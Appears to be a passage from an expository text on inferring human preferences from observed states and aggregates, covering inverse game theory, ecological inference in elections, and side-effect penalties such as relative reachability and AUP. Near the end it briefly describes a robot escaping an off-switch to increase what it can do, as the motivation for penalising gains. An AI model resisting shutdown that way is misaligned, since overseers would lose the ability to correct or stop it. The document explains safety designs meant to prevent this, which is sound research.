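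RLSP and Deep RLSP would in effect treat the bare ground as the choice of one agent in charge of both herds. That agent would collect both payoffs, which add up to 6 if she restrains both herds and 4 if she grazes both heavily, so she would seldom leave the pasture bare. To see how far this misleads, compare the real herders with an imaginary pair who like bare ground, and who each gain 2 units when the other grazes heavily instead of losing 2. With β = 1, the probabilities of a bare pasture are:

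| What the herders want | If one agent controls both herds | If each herder chooses separately |
|---|---|---|
| A green pasture | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| A bare pasture | 0.91 | 0.53 |

Under the single-agent model, one bare pasture favours the hypothesis that the herders want bare ground by more than 12 to one, and a robot that relied on this might clear away new grass to help them. The equilibrium model, in which each herder responds to their own payoffs, doesn't support that conclusion, but it doesn't support the right one either. Both kinds of herder gain 1 unit by grazing their own animals heavily, so they behave identically, however they feel about the other herder's animals. An observer who started at even odds is therefore still at even odds after any number of bare summers.

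To learn that the herders prefer a green pasture, an observer needs to see them in different circumstances. They might agree on a quota and pay someone to enforce it, which would make no sense for people who liked bare ground. Or one herder might buy out the other, which would make the single-agent model correct. If the new owner restrains both herds, that favours a wish for green pasture by more than 200 to one.

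### What inverse game theory can recover

In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) called inferring payoffs from strategic behaviour the inverse equilibrium problem. Their observer sees what every player did in a sample of outcomes, and knows the relevant features of each outcome, such as how much milk a herder got and how much grass was left. A player's payoff is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights.

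No player controls the outcome alone, so the observer can't assume that anyone got the outcome they liked best. Waugh and colleagues instead use *regret*, the average amount a player would have gained by switching to another action while the others did the same as before. A herder on the bare pasture would have got 1 instead of 2 by restraining, so the regret is −1. If both herders had restrained, it would be +1, because either could have got 4 instead of 3 by not restraining.

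The method searches for a prediction of joint behaviour with no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever the true weights are. Many predictions usually qualify, so it picks the one with the most entropy, which is roughly the one that requires the fewest assumptions. It also produces weights, but its guarantees concern what the players will do. It can predict their behaviour in a new game with the same features, such as after the herders have fenced the pasture into two plots, provided that preferences that fit the old behaviour well also fit the new.

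The method needs fairly little data. The proof in a later version, by Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), implies that the number of observations T is large enough if

T ≥ ln(2M / δ) / (2ε²),

where M is the number of possible switches, ε is the acceptable error relative to the scale of the payoffs, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, two herders with two possible switches each require about 254 observations. A game with a hundred times as many switches requires only about 484.

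Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, assume that the observer knows the equilibrium itself, meaning the exact probability p of every combination of actions. They look for all the payoffs that would make it an equilibrium. A player's payoff function u has to satisfy

Σ p(a, b) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(a, b) · u(a′, b)

for every action a and every alternative a′, where the sums run over everything the other players might do, b. On the bare pasture, both herders graze heavily with probability 1, so only one comparison is left:

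u(heavy, heavy) ≥ u(restrain, heavy).

The real herders' payoffs satisfy this, because 2 is more than 1. The payoffs of herders who like bare ground also satisfy it, as does a payoff of zero for everything. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude the zeros by requiring the payoffs to add up to 1. But the value of a green pasture doesn't appear in the comparison, so the evidence doesn't determine it.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers also studied how much computation the inference takes. Twenty herders with two options each have over a million possible outcomes, and a general payoff function assigns a number to every outcome. If each herder's payoff depends only on their own choice and those of four neighbours, 32 numbers per herder are enough. They proved that a computer can find suitable payoffs efficiently when the observer knows who affects whom. If the observer has to work that out too, the problem is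 in general NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Watching the same players in several games narrows the set of possible payoffs, for example when the same drivers cross a city on days with different roads closed.

Another paper called *Inverse Game Theory*, subtitled *An Incenter-Based Approach*, picks a single answer from the set. It uses the incentre, roughly the point with the most room on every side, because this makes the estimate robust. For the pasture, this would still mean choosing among payoffs that the evidence can't distinguish.

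*Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning* deals with games that unfold over time, usually Markov games. A Markov game is a Markov decision process in which the combined actions of several agents determine the next state. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) considers two opponents who each choose Boltzmann-rationally in response to the other. If their behaviour provides enough independent comparisons to fix every unknown, only one reward function fits it. Otherwise, the method returns the whole set of reward functions that fit.

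*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also infers how reliably the players choose. Larger rewards and fewer mistakes have the same effect on behaviour, as in RLSP, so the paper fixes the overall size of the reward weights at 1. The answer is then unique if the observer knows the rules of the game and has enough independent comparisons, and the players don't choose completely at random.

In these competitive games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single reward function describes both. The herders' payoffs add up to anything from 4 to 6, so each herder needs a separate one. *MA-UITD* (2026) infers a reward function for each agent from recordings of their behaviour, and it covers games like the herders', a version of the prisoner's dilemma. According to the paper, observers can't identify such rewards uniquely without extra assumptions, so it looks for a representative set of reward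 functions and doesn't claim to recover the true ones.

All these methods start from what each player did, which a bare pasture doesn't record. An observer who arrives afterwards has to add up the possibilities, as in the vase example, but with two reward functions:

P(s | r₁, r₂) = Σ P(s | τ) · P(τ | r₁, r₂).

Here τ includes the actions of both herders, and its probability depends on how each responds to the other. If each agent chooses from five actions at every step, two agents have about 9 × 10²⁷ possible joint sequences over 20 steps, compared with 95 trillion for Alice alone.

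### Inferring actions from blame

People who were present may know who did what, and an observer can learn something from who they blame. Davis, Allen and colleagues tested this in *Inference from social evaluation* (2025) with a story about three fishermen. Each has a strength of 1, 2 or 3, which is the number of sacks of fish he can catch in a day or the number of fallen trees he can clear from the road. They can sell fish only if the road is clear, and they share the money equally. They know each other's strengths but can't discuss who should do what.

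In the model, the blame each man receives is a weighted sum of two numbers. The first is 1 − p(a), where p(a) is the probability that a sensible person in his position would have done what he did. The second is

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other men who would have had to act differently for his own choice to decide whether the group got the best result. Bayes' rule then turns the reasoning round, from blame to what happened.

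In two of the scenarios, men with strengths 1, 1 and 3 all went fishing, and participants had to infer how many trees had blocked the road. When the two weaker men got most of the blame, the most common answer was one tree, which either of them could have cleared while the strong man fished. When the strong man got most of the blame, the most common answer was three trees, which only he could have cleared alone. The men did the same things in both scenarios, so participants must have used the blame to infer the number of trees.

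Fifty people judged 36 scenarios, after the researchers excluded another 40 people for failing attention checks. *Who went fishing?*, an earlier report of the experiment by Davis, Allen and Gerstenberg, gives a correlation of 0.85 between the full model and participants' answers. The correlation was 0.84 for a version based only on whether each man had acted sensibly, and 0.64 for one based only on whether his choice had made the difference.

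A separate experiment with 59 participants found, however, that both considerations matter when people assign blame themselves. This mismatch can lead to mistakes. Suppose two men are equally suited to clearing the road, each reasonably expects the other to do it, and both go fishing. Others may blame them because either could have prevented the failure, and someone who hears only about the blame may conclude that they acted foolishly.

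The fishermen all wanted the same thing, so participants inferred the fishermen's actions and strengths, and the trees, but not what the fishermen wanted. Participants also knew that the fishermen weren't blaming each other, whereas two herders arguing over a bare pasture would each have a reason to blame the other.

### Trails and other shared signals

Agents can also coordinate by changing the environment they share, which is called *stigmergy*. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner give ants' scent trails as an example. An ant that has found food leaves scent on its way home, and other ants follow the trail and add to it. The ants don't need to meet or work out what the first ant wanted.

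Suppose 20 ants a minute each add one unit of scent to a trail, and a tenth of the scent evaporates every minute. The trail settles at about 200 units. If the food runs out and the ants stop adding scent, half of it disappears in under seven minutes. A strong trail is therefore good evidence that ants are collecting food now. An old piano, by contrast, may still be in a house long after anyone there wants to play it. But the trail is weak evidence that the ants prefer this food to another source nearby, because most of them followed scent that was already there, much as walkers follow a desire path.

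People coordinate in similar ways. If Bob leaves an empty milk carton by the front door, Carol may buy milk when she goes out. She would probably do so whether he put it there to remind her or just forgot to throw it away, but the carton is a message only if he meant it as a reminder.

### Objects placed as messages

People reserve a seat with a hat or a parking space with an ironing board, though anyone could move either in seconds. Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger, in *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals* (2023), studied how people interpret such objects, using the example of a broom leaning across a doorway. Someone who wanted to physically block the doorway would have used something heavier, so the broom is probably a sign to keep out.

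Lopez-Brau's dissertation gives the model and the experiments in detail. An *enforcer* arranges some objects and leaves, and a *decider* arrives later and chooses what to do. The decider values action a in scene s at

R(a) − C(a, s) + φ · ℓ(a),

where R(a) is what the action is worth to the decider and C(a, s) is the effort it takes. The last term contains the decider's belief that the enforcer wants that action, ℓ(a), and how much the decider cares about the enforcer's wishes, φ. The decider forms this belief by considering what would have made the enforcer's effort worthwhile.

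Suppose a visitor prefers door B to door A by 3 units, and each boulder in front of a door adds 1 unit of effort. If φ is 0, an enforcer who wants her to use door A has to put four boulders in front of door B. If φ is 10 and one boulder makes her 90% sure that the enforcer wants her to use door A, that belief favors door A by 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 units, so one boulder is enough.

To test the model, the researchers showed 80 people pictures of farms where a farmer had put one, two or three boulders in front of the pomegranate trees. Half of the participants were told that passing hikers would mistake the boulders for part of the landscape. These participants inferred that a farmer who used more boulders expected hikers to want pomegranates more. The other half were told that hikers would know the farmer had put the boulders there. These participants took one boulder as a sign that the farmer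 expected cooperative hikers, and three as a sign that she expected uncooperative hikers who were keen on pomegranates.

The model's predictions correlated with participants' answers at r = 0.97. The correlation fell to 0.29 when the model left out the effort that boulders added for the hikers, but only to 0.91 when it left out the farmer's own effort. Participants therefore seem to have relied mainly on how much the boulders got in the hikers' way.

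Further experiments used pictures of doors and didn't explain what anyone knew. The table gives the percentage of participants who thought they should stay out.

| Participants | Object | In the doorway | Beside the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 people in the United States | Ordinary, such as a plant or chair | 87.5% | 60% |
| 133 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia | Ordinary, such as a plant or chair | 85.7% | 30.1% |
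| 60 people in the United States | Conventional, such as a traffic cone | 100% | 93.3% |

The Tsimane' farm and forage in the Amazon, so their answers make it less likely that the inference depends on American habits. The traffic cone meant the same thing wherever it stood, presumably because people had already learned its meaning. With ordinary objects, participants had to infer the meaning from the small obstacle the objects created.

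In the first of these experiments, participants knew that someone was trying to tell them something, and they could answer only that they should or shouldn't use the door. The result therefore doesn't show how often people would recognise a plant as a message. In another experiment, which is closer to that question, eighty people saw one door with an object in the way and one with the same object beside it. When asked where someone was trying to tell them something, 72.5% picked the door with the object in the way.

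RLSP cannot represent such a message. It would account for the broom by assigning some value to a broom in that position, so a robot might step over it without moving it and go through the door.

### When people know that an observer is looking

Anyone who knows that an observer will act on a trace has a reason to arrange it with that observer in mind. People already do this for one another, for instance by displaying luxury goods. If Alice knows that her robot copies how she keeps things, she might fold one towel with unusual care as an example.

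When people want different things, staging the traces they leave can hide what each of them wants. Suppose Bob likes the flat at 19 °C and Carol likes it at 22 °C. A robot takes the temperature at which each of them leaves the thermostat as the one they want, and sets it to the average, 20.5 °C. If Bob works this out, he can leave the dial at 16 °C, which brings the average down to 19 °C. Carol can then leave it at 28 °C, which brings the average up to 22 °C. Eventually Bob leaves the dial at its minimum and Carol leaves it at its maximum, and the robot can tell who prefers a warmer flat but not what temperature either of them wants.

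The traces Bob and Carol left before they knew about the robot can't have been meant to influence it, so they are more trustworthy, though they gradually go out of date. Habits are also harder to fake than a dial setting, since Carol is unlikely to sleep under extra blankets for months to convince the robot that she feels the cold.

To correct for exaggeration, the robot would have to know what Bob believes about it. He may not realise that it learns from the thermostat, or he may exaggerate even more because he expects it to discount his setting. Similarly, participants in the farm experiment interpreted the same three boulders differently when they knew that hikers would recognise the farmer's work.

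Changing how the robot uses the evidence may be easier. If it followed a fixed timetable, using Bob's setting on some days and Carol's on others, neither would gain by exaggerating.

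## Inferring individuals' preferences from group totals

Sometimes the only surviving record of what people did is a group total, such as the count of discarded beer cans for a whole neighbourhood of Tucson. Working out individuals' behaviour or preferences from such totals is called *ecological inference*, from an old use of "ecological" for figures that describe an environment, such as a county, instead of the people in it. Election results are the most common case, because secret ballots are designed to leave no record of how people voted except the count.

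### Literacy in the 1930 census

The classic warning about such inferences is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Robinson used US census figures for people aged ten or over to correlate illiteracy with race and with foreign birth, first across individuals and then across areas. In the second case, he treated each state or region as a single observation, with, for example, a percentage of immigrants and a percentage of people who couldn't read.

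| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Someone with only the state figures would have greatly overestimated the first relationship and got the direction of the second wrong. In fact, 9.9% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States.

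Area totals can mislead because they don't show the overlap between two groups. New England had 76,000 Black residents in this age range and 244,000 residents who couldn't read. Anything from none to all of the 76,000 could have been illiterate without changing either total. The census takers also recorded the overlap, which was about 4,000.

A reversal like the one for foreign birth is easy to produce. Suppose that immigrants make up 20% of one state, where 8% of immigrants and 2% of natives can't read. In another state, immigrants make up 2% of the population, and 14% of immigrants and 7% of natives can't read. Immigrants are less literate than natives in both states, yet the state with more immigrants has less illiteracy overall, 3.2% against 7.1%. Something similar probably happened in 1930, because immigrants had settled mainly in states where native literacy was high.

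Robinson also gave the exact relationship between the correlations:

r_area = [ r − r_within · √(1 − η_X²) · √(1 − η_Y²) ] / (η_X · η_Y).

Here r is the correlation for individuals across the whole country, and r_within is the average correlation inside the areas. Each η measures how strongly a characteristic clusters by area, from 0 for no clustering to 1 for complete separation. A small difference in r_within, which the totals don't record, can change the sign of the correlation between areas. If r = 0.2, η_X = 0.5 and η_Y = 0.2, the correlation between areas is 0.73 when r_within is 0.15 and −0.12 when r_within is 0.25.

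### What the totals for one precinct rule out

Robinson concluded that correlations between areas can't replace correlations between individuals. Researchers kept looking for something better, since totals are often all they have.

Consider a precinct, a small area for which officials publish election results. Let X be group one's share of the voters, b the proportion of group one who voted for a candidate, and w the proportion of everyone else who did. The candidate's overall support T is then

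T = b · X + w · (1 − X).

This *accounting identity* holds exactly in every precinct, however people vote. X and T are public, but b and w are not, so there is one equation for two unknowns.

Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out in 1953 that b and w also have to lie between 0 and 1, which rules out many combinations. Group one's support is lowest when everyone else's is as high as possible, and the reverse, so

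max(0, (T − (1 − X)) / X) ≤ b ≤ min(1, T / X),

max(0, (T − X) / (1 − X)) ≤ w ≤ min(1, T / (1 − X)).

Suppose X = 0.6 and T = 0.7. If everybody outside group one voted for the candidate, they supplied 0.4 of the 0.7. The other 0.3 came from group one, so b is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If everybody in group one voted for the candidate instead, they supplied 0.6. The other 0.1 came from outside the group, so w is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. So b lies between 0.5 and 1, and w between 0.25 and 1.

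The two rates can't vary independently within these limits, because the identity requires w = 1.75 − 1.5b. Even so, group one could support the candidate at twice the other group's rate or at half of it.

Bounds are usually tighter for a larger group. *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 1998) describes a precinct with 100 Hispanic and 400 non-Hispanic voters, where a Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes. The candidate's support could be anywhere from 0 to 22.5% among non-Hispanic voters and from 0 to 90% among Hispanic voters.

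### Goodman's straight line

In 1953 the statistician Leo Goodman described a way to get a single answer by using many precincts together. If b and w are on average the same everywhere, the identity is the equation of a straight line:

T = w + (b − w) · X.

The researcher plots each precinct's T against its X and fits a line. The line's height at X = 0 estimates w, and its height at X = 1 estimates b. The values of b and w can vary between precincts, but the method assumes that this variation is unrelated to X, which is called the *constancy assumption*. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) note in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* that Goodman himself warned against relying on this assumption.

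Suppose two precincts are of equal size. In one, X is 0.2 and T is 0.3. In the other, X is 0.4 and T is 0.5. The line through these two points reaches T = 1.1 at X = 1, which would mean that 110% of group one voted for the candidate.

If the true figure for group one is 60% in both precincts, everyone else's support must be 22.5% in the first and 43% in the second, perhaps because the second is in a city. Goodman's line then wrongly attributes some of the other people's support to group one. Researchers call this *aggregation bias*.

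Freedman and colleagues also consider a *neighbourhood model*, which makes the opposite assumption that people in the same precinct vote alike whatever their group. In their example, Hispanic voters are a fifth of the precinct, so the model attributes a fifth of the 90 votes to them, or 18. The methods give very different answers for the two precincts above:

| Method | Support in group one | Support among others | Difference |
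|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Duncan and Davis's bounds | 0 to 1 | 0.14 to 0.57 | −0.57 to 0.86 |
| Goodman's line | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Neighbourhood model | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

An impossible estimate can arise even when the constancy assumption is true. If group one is a small minority everywhere, the researcher has to extend the line far beyond the data to reach X = 1, and a little random variation can push the estimate above 100% or below zero.

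Even an estimate that looks possible can be badly wrong. Kuriwaki and McCartan give the example of George Wallace, who ran for president in 1968 as a segregationist. Wallace did worse in South Carolina counties with more Black residents, but better in such counties in North Carolina. A line fitted to North Carolina's counties would therefore imply that Black voters liked him more than other voters did. In a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states said they had voted for him. The line is wrong because white voters in North Carolina supported Wallace most strongly where more Black people lived, and it attributes their votes to Black voters.

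### King's method

King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, combined Goodman's idea with the bounds. Each precinct's totals restrict b and w to a line, such as w = 1.75 − 1.5b. King assumes that all the precincts' pairs (b, w) come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that no rate falls below 0 or rises above 1. The method finds the centre and spread that make the observed totals most likely, then estimates where each precinct probably lies on its own line. King compares this to a medical scan, which reconstructs an image of the body from many X-rays taken along different lines.

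In the earlier precinct, where X = 0.6 and T = 0.7, suppose the distribution is centred on b = 0.8 and w = 0.4. Those rates would give a total of 0.64, so the method has to divide the remaining 0.06 between the two groups. If b and w vary equally and independently between precincts, it estimates b at about 0.87 and w at about 0.45 (ignoring the cut-off). If w varies three times as much as b, it adjusts w more and estimates them at about 0.82 and 0.52, which fits the precinct's total just as exactly.

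King's method therefore can't produce an impossible result. But the basic version uses the same distribution for every precinct, whatever its X. Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that this is Goodman's constancy assumption again, so aggregation bias affects both methods. King also described an extended version that lets the distribution depend on other facts about a precinct. In *If the Assumption Fits*, Tam Cho agreed that this version can correct some of the problems, but found it hard to apply properly in most cases.

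### The dispute over King's solution

King checked his method against data where the individuals' behaviour was known, including voter registration by race in the 1960s South and poverty by sex in South Carolina. He reported accurate estimates and realistic measures of uncertainty, even where older methods implied that −20% of African Americans had voted.

Freedman and colleagues found in their own tests that King's estimates were far from the truth and no better than Goodman's. The neighbourhood model did best. King (1999) replied in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* that the critics had misunderstood his approach and their own results, and had refused to share their data and software. Freedman and colleagues answered in *Rejoinder to King* that King's method works when its assumptions hold, but that its diagnostic checks don't distinguish cases where it works from cases where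 it fails.

Freedman had helped to develop the neighbourhood model, so each side was reporting a success for its own method. The model's success also depends a lot on the data. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, show that its estimate of the difference between two groups is always Goodman's estimate multiplied by

γ = (variance of X between precincts) / (variance of group membership between individuals).

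In the two-precinct example, γ is 0.01/0.21, or about 0.05, which reduces Goodman's difference of 1.00 to 0.05. Unless the groups live almost entirely apart, the neighbourhood model will give a small difference, which will be accurate only where the groups vote alike.

The criticism of the diagnostics matters more, because a researcher with only totals can't check the answer. A later simulation supports part of it. In *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025) generated data from the distribution that King assumes, except that its centre depended on precinct characteristics that were also related to X. When King's method ignored those characteristics, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 22% of the time. Including them raised that to 74%, which is still too low.

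### Tests against voter files and ballots

North Carolina publishes each registered voter's race, party and precinct, so Kuriwaki and McCartan could compare estimates from group totals with the actual figures for 5.1 million people. Among Black voters, 73.8% had registered as Democrats, compared with 19.5% of white voters, a gap of 54 points. King's method put the gap at 72 points because its estimate was about 12 points too high for Black voters and 6 too low for white voters. All four methods they tested overestimated the gap, and Goodman's line again gave some impossible results, such as −2% of Black voters registering as Republicans.

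Black voters in mostly Black precincts were more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere. These precincts strongly influence the line's value at X = 1, so the estimate describes their Black voters better than Black voters in general.

In their other test, Kuriwaki and McCartan used the methods to estimate how many Biden voters and Trump voters chose the opposite party for the House of Representatives. Anonymous records of individual ballots from 63 congressional districts in 2020 showed that 5.2% of major-party presidential voters had split their votes this way, but the methods generally estimated too few. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Biden voters chose the Republican candidate for the House, while a fitted line gave an estimate of 9%, along with an impossible 102% for Trump voters.

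Both errors make groups look more uniform than they are. People who live mostly among their own group are often its most typical members, and their precincts affect the estimate most.

### Weaker assumptions

Researchers can relax the constancy assumption by comparing only precincts that are alike in other ways. Write Z for a precinct's other characteristics, such as its income, age and distance from a city, and N for its number of voters. McCartan and Kuriwaki require only that

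E[b | Z, X, N] = E[b | Z],

and the same for w, where E means the average. In words, among precincts with the same Z, knowing how many people belong to group one doesn't help to predict how its members vote. They call this *coarsening at random*. The estimate then takes three steps:

1. Fit a model in which b and w can change with Z.
2. For each precinct, predict support if everyone there belonged to group one and its Z stayed the same.
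3. Average the predictions, giving each precinct weight according to how many members of group one live there.

Their full method adds a correction that makes the estimates less sensitive to mistakes in the fitted model. They tested it on party registration in 1,759 precincts around Miami, where the constancy assumption is false. In neighbourhoods where most Hispanic voters were of Cuban origin, 40% of Hispanic voters had registered as Republicans, against 24% elsewhere. Goodman's line overestimated Republican registration by 9 points for both white and Hispanic voters, and gave negative numbers for Black and Asian voters. With 16 characteristics of each precinct and its location included, the errors were 2 points for white voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters. The estimate for Asian voters improved by more than 10 points but remained imprecise, because few live in the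 area.

The improvement was smaller in North Carolina, where adding such characteristics reduced the error in the gap between Black and white voters by only 6 points. One reason is that adjustment can remove the variation the method depends on. Counties where slavery was widespread in 1860 had more Black residents in 1968, and Wallace got more votes there. Comparing only counties with similar histories would make the assumption more believable, but the proportion of Black residents varies little among such counties.

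Researchers also can't adjust for things they haven't measured. McCartan and Kuriwaki therefore calculate how strongly an unmeasured characteristic would have to be related to both X and T to change the conclusion. In North Carolina, they couldn't think of one strong enough to eliminate the gap, so it is much more certain that a large gap exists than how large it is. In the Wallace example, however, ignoring which state each county is in could reverse the answer.

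Elzayn and colleagues avoid choosing a single answer. They need to know only the direction of two relationships:

- whether members of group one score higher than other people in the same area
- whether people, whichever group they belong to, score higher in areas where group one is more common

If both answers are yes, the neighbourhood model underestimates the difference and Goodman's line overestimates it, so the true difference lies between the two estimates. In the two-precinct example, the neighbourhood model gives 0.05, Goodman's line gives 1.00, and the true difference is 0.29.

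Elzayn and colleagues applied this to Covid-19 vaccination in US counties. Democrats might be keener on vaccination than Republicans in the same county, and counties with more Democrats might also have policies and social norms that encourage it. Health records for about a million people, linked to voter registration, supported both assumptions. From the county totals, they estimated that between 61% and 81% of Democrats and between 33% and 56% of Republicans were vaccinated. Their range for the difference between the parties was about 67% narrower than the one from Duncan and Davis's bounds, and it excluded zero. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* also reports ranges. It lets each group's behaviour change steadily with X, and the researchers collected 8,430 datasets with known answers to test the results.

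### Use in voting-rights cases

In Voting Rights Act cases in the United States, expert witnesses estimate each group's votes from precinct totals to show that voting is racially polarised. If a white majority consistently votes against the candidates whom Black or Hispanic voters prefer, those voters may never elect anyone they want, and courts have sometimes required states to redraw districts in response.

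In the late 1980s, court rulings focused on whether polarised voting existed, whatever its causes. Some scholars concluded that they shouldn't adjust for characteristics such as income, because that might remove the difference the courts had asked about. Kuriwaki and McCartan disagree. Their adjustment estimates how group members vote in each kind of place, then averages those estimates over the places where members live. This gives the group's overall support, including any part that income explains.

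If the exaggeration found in North Carolina is common, it would tend to help the side alleging polarisation. It would seldom decide a case where the true gap is 54 points, but it could decide one where the true gap is small.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* may make such evidence less useful. *Bang, Bang, Bang* (Karlan, 2026) argues that the decision "kills off" the Voting Rights Act. *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) reports that the ruling undid a legal victory for Black voters in Mississippi that was supposed to lead to special elections for the state supreme court. An election-law expert quoted in *WashU Expert* (Schoenherr, 2026) says the 2026 midterm results may have softened the immediate political effect, but the long-term consequences for minority representation remain.

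### From totals to reward functions

Even a perfect estimate of how a group voted describes only behaviour, which may differ from preferences. For example, a voter may choose their second-favourite candidate because their favourite has no chance of winning. Some methods try to infer preferences directly from totals by including a model of how people choose.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (2017), consider an observer who knows how the environment works but sees only a summary of each trajectory, such as how long it took. The probability of a summary σ is the same kind of sum as for an observed state:

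P(σ | r) = Σ P(σ | τ) · P(τ | r).

There are usually too many trajectories to add up, so the method uses simulation. It picks a possible reward function, trains a simulated agent to pursue it, and summarises the agent's behaviour in the same way as the real data. The closer the two summaries are, the more probability the method assigns to that reward function. Training an agent for every candidate would be slow, so the method also learns to predict how well untried candidates would match, and uses these predictions to choose which to try next.

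Suppose Alice can cross a room in 8 steps over a carpet or in 12 steps around it, and her crossings average 11 steps. She must be going around three times out of four. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she values the longer route ln 3, or about 1.1 units, more than the shorter one overall. If each step lowers her utility by half a unit, the detour lowers it by 2 units, so keeping off the carpet must be worth about 3.1 units to her. But if the average comes from four people, perhaps three always go around and the fourth always walks straight across. The average doesn't show whether anyone in the house is happy to walk on the carpet.

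Economists estimate preferences from sales figures, which have the same problem. The best-known method comes from *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (1995), in which Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes inferred what American car buyers wanted from each model's share of the market. Buyer i values car j at

V_ij = β_i · x_j − α_i · p_j + ξ_j,

where x_j lists features such as size and power, p_j is the price, and ξ_j stands for qualities that buyers notice but the researcher can't measure. The weights β_i and α_i differ between buyers. Each buyer chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with buying nothing as one of the options, and averaging over buyers gives the predicted market shares. The method guesses how widely tastes vary, then finds the average appeal of each car that would reproduce its share exactly. Whatever the features and price don't explain must be ξ_j. Cars with better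 hidden qualities tend to cost more, which can make buyers seem not to mind high prices. To correct for this, the method uses facts that affect a car's price but should be unrelated to its hidden qualities, such as the features of competing cars. It keeps the tastes for which the leftover ξ_j really is unrelated to those facts.

Variation in people's tastes is difficult to infer from totals alone. If an office kitchen uses equal numbers of coffee pods and tea bags, everyone may like both equally, or half the staff may drink only coffee and the other half only tea. Suppose the office then adds a second coffee that is just as good. Tea's share should fall to a third if nobody has a preference, but stay at half if the staff are divided. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes could use twenty years of car sales, during which the range of cars changed. A robot that reorders supplies by counting what is in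 the bin would need a similar change in the choice of drinks before it could tell whether anyone would mind if it stopped buying tea.

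## Using the existing state to limit side effects

A robot that can't tell whether anyone would miss the tea can keep buying it. Leaving things as people have arranged them is often a sensible default, because most changes make the arrangement worse.

Alice has a room with 20 objects, each of which could go in any of ten places. She would be happy with two of the ten for each object, and she has put 18 of the objects in places she likes. If a robot moves a random object to a random new place, it spoils a good placement with probability 0.9 × 8/9, or 0.80, and corrects a bad one with probability 0.1 × 2/9, or 0.02. If the objects had been placed at random, only a fifth would be in good places on average, and both probabilities would be 0.18. The reason to leave things alone is therefore that Alice has already arranged most of them the way she wants.

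A *side effect* is a change an agent makes that is no part of its assigned task. Several research groups have built penalties for side effects on this default, without trying to infer what Alice wants. The agent gets its usual reward, minus a charge for how far it has moved the world from some standard of comparison:

r(s, a) − λ · d(s′; b).

Here s′ is the state after the action, b is the *baseline* state it is compared with, d measures how far apart the two states are, and λ is now the weight of the penalty.

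Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why they prefer a penalty for side effects to a strict ban. A robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a ban on irreversible changes would rule out omelettes. Suppose instead that breaking something carries a penalty of 5 points. The robot will walk around a vase if the detour reduces its reward by only 1 point, but it will still break the eggs for an omelette worth 50.

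### Measuring what an agent puts out of reach

The simplest choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change, so a robot that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free. *Relative reachability* instead asks how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; b) = (1/N) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all N states x. R(s; x) is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to get from s to x, and 0 if it can't get there. The sum counts only permanent losses when γ = 1, but also counts delays when γ is slightly below 1.

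Three vases, each whole or broken, have eight possible combinations, and a robot that starts with all three whole can reach any of them. Breaking one vase leaves four combinations reachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875. Each broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. In a room with 100 vases, a robot that had already broken ten would add less than 0.001 to its penalty by breaking the other 90.

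*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces the list of states with a list of goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Q_i(s, a) is the most of auxiliary reward i that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Suppose a robot could collect 8, 5 and 3 units of three auxiliary rewards if it did nothing, but 6, 5 and 1 after knocking over a vase. The changes add up to 4 and the total for doing nothing is 16, so the penalty is 0.25λ.

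Turner and colleagues generated these auxiliary rewards at random. Random rewards can still protect things people care about, because a broken vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. In their tests, five random reward functions were enough to prevent side effects.

Relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas AUP also penalises gains, to discourage robots from resisting correction. A robot that its designers are about to switch off can pursue hardly any goals afterwards, so escaping the switch greatly increases what it can do. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the escape. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage improvements. For example, AUP penalises a robot for mending a broken tool, because the robot can then do more than before.

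*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, treats the two measures as members of one family. Relative reachability is roughly AUP with one auxiliary goal for each state and no penalty for gains.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

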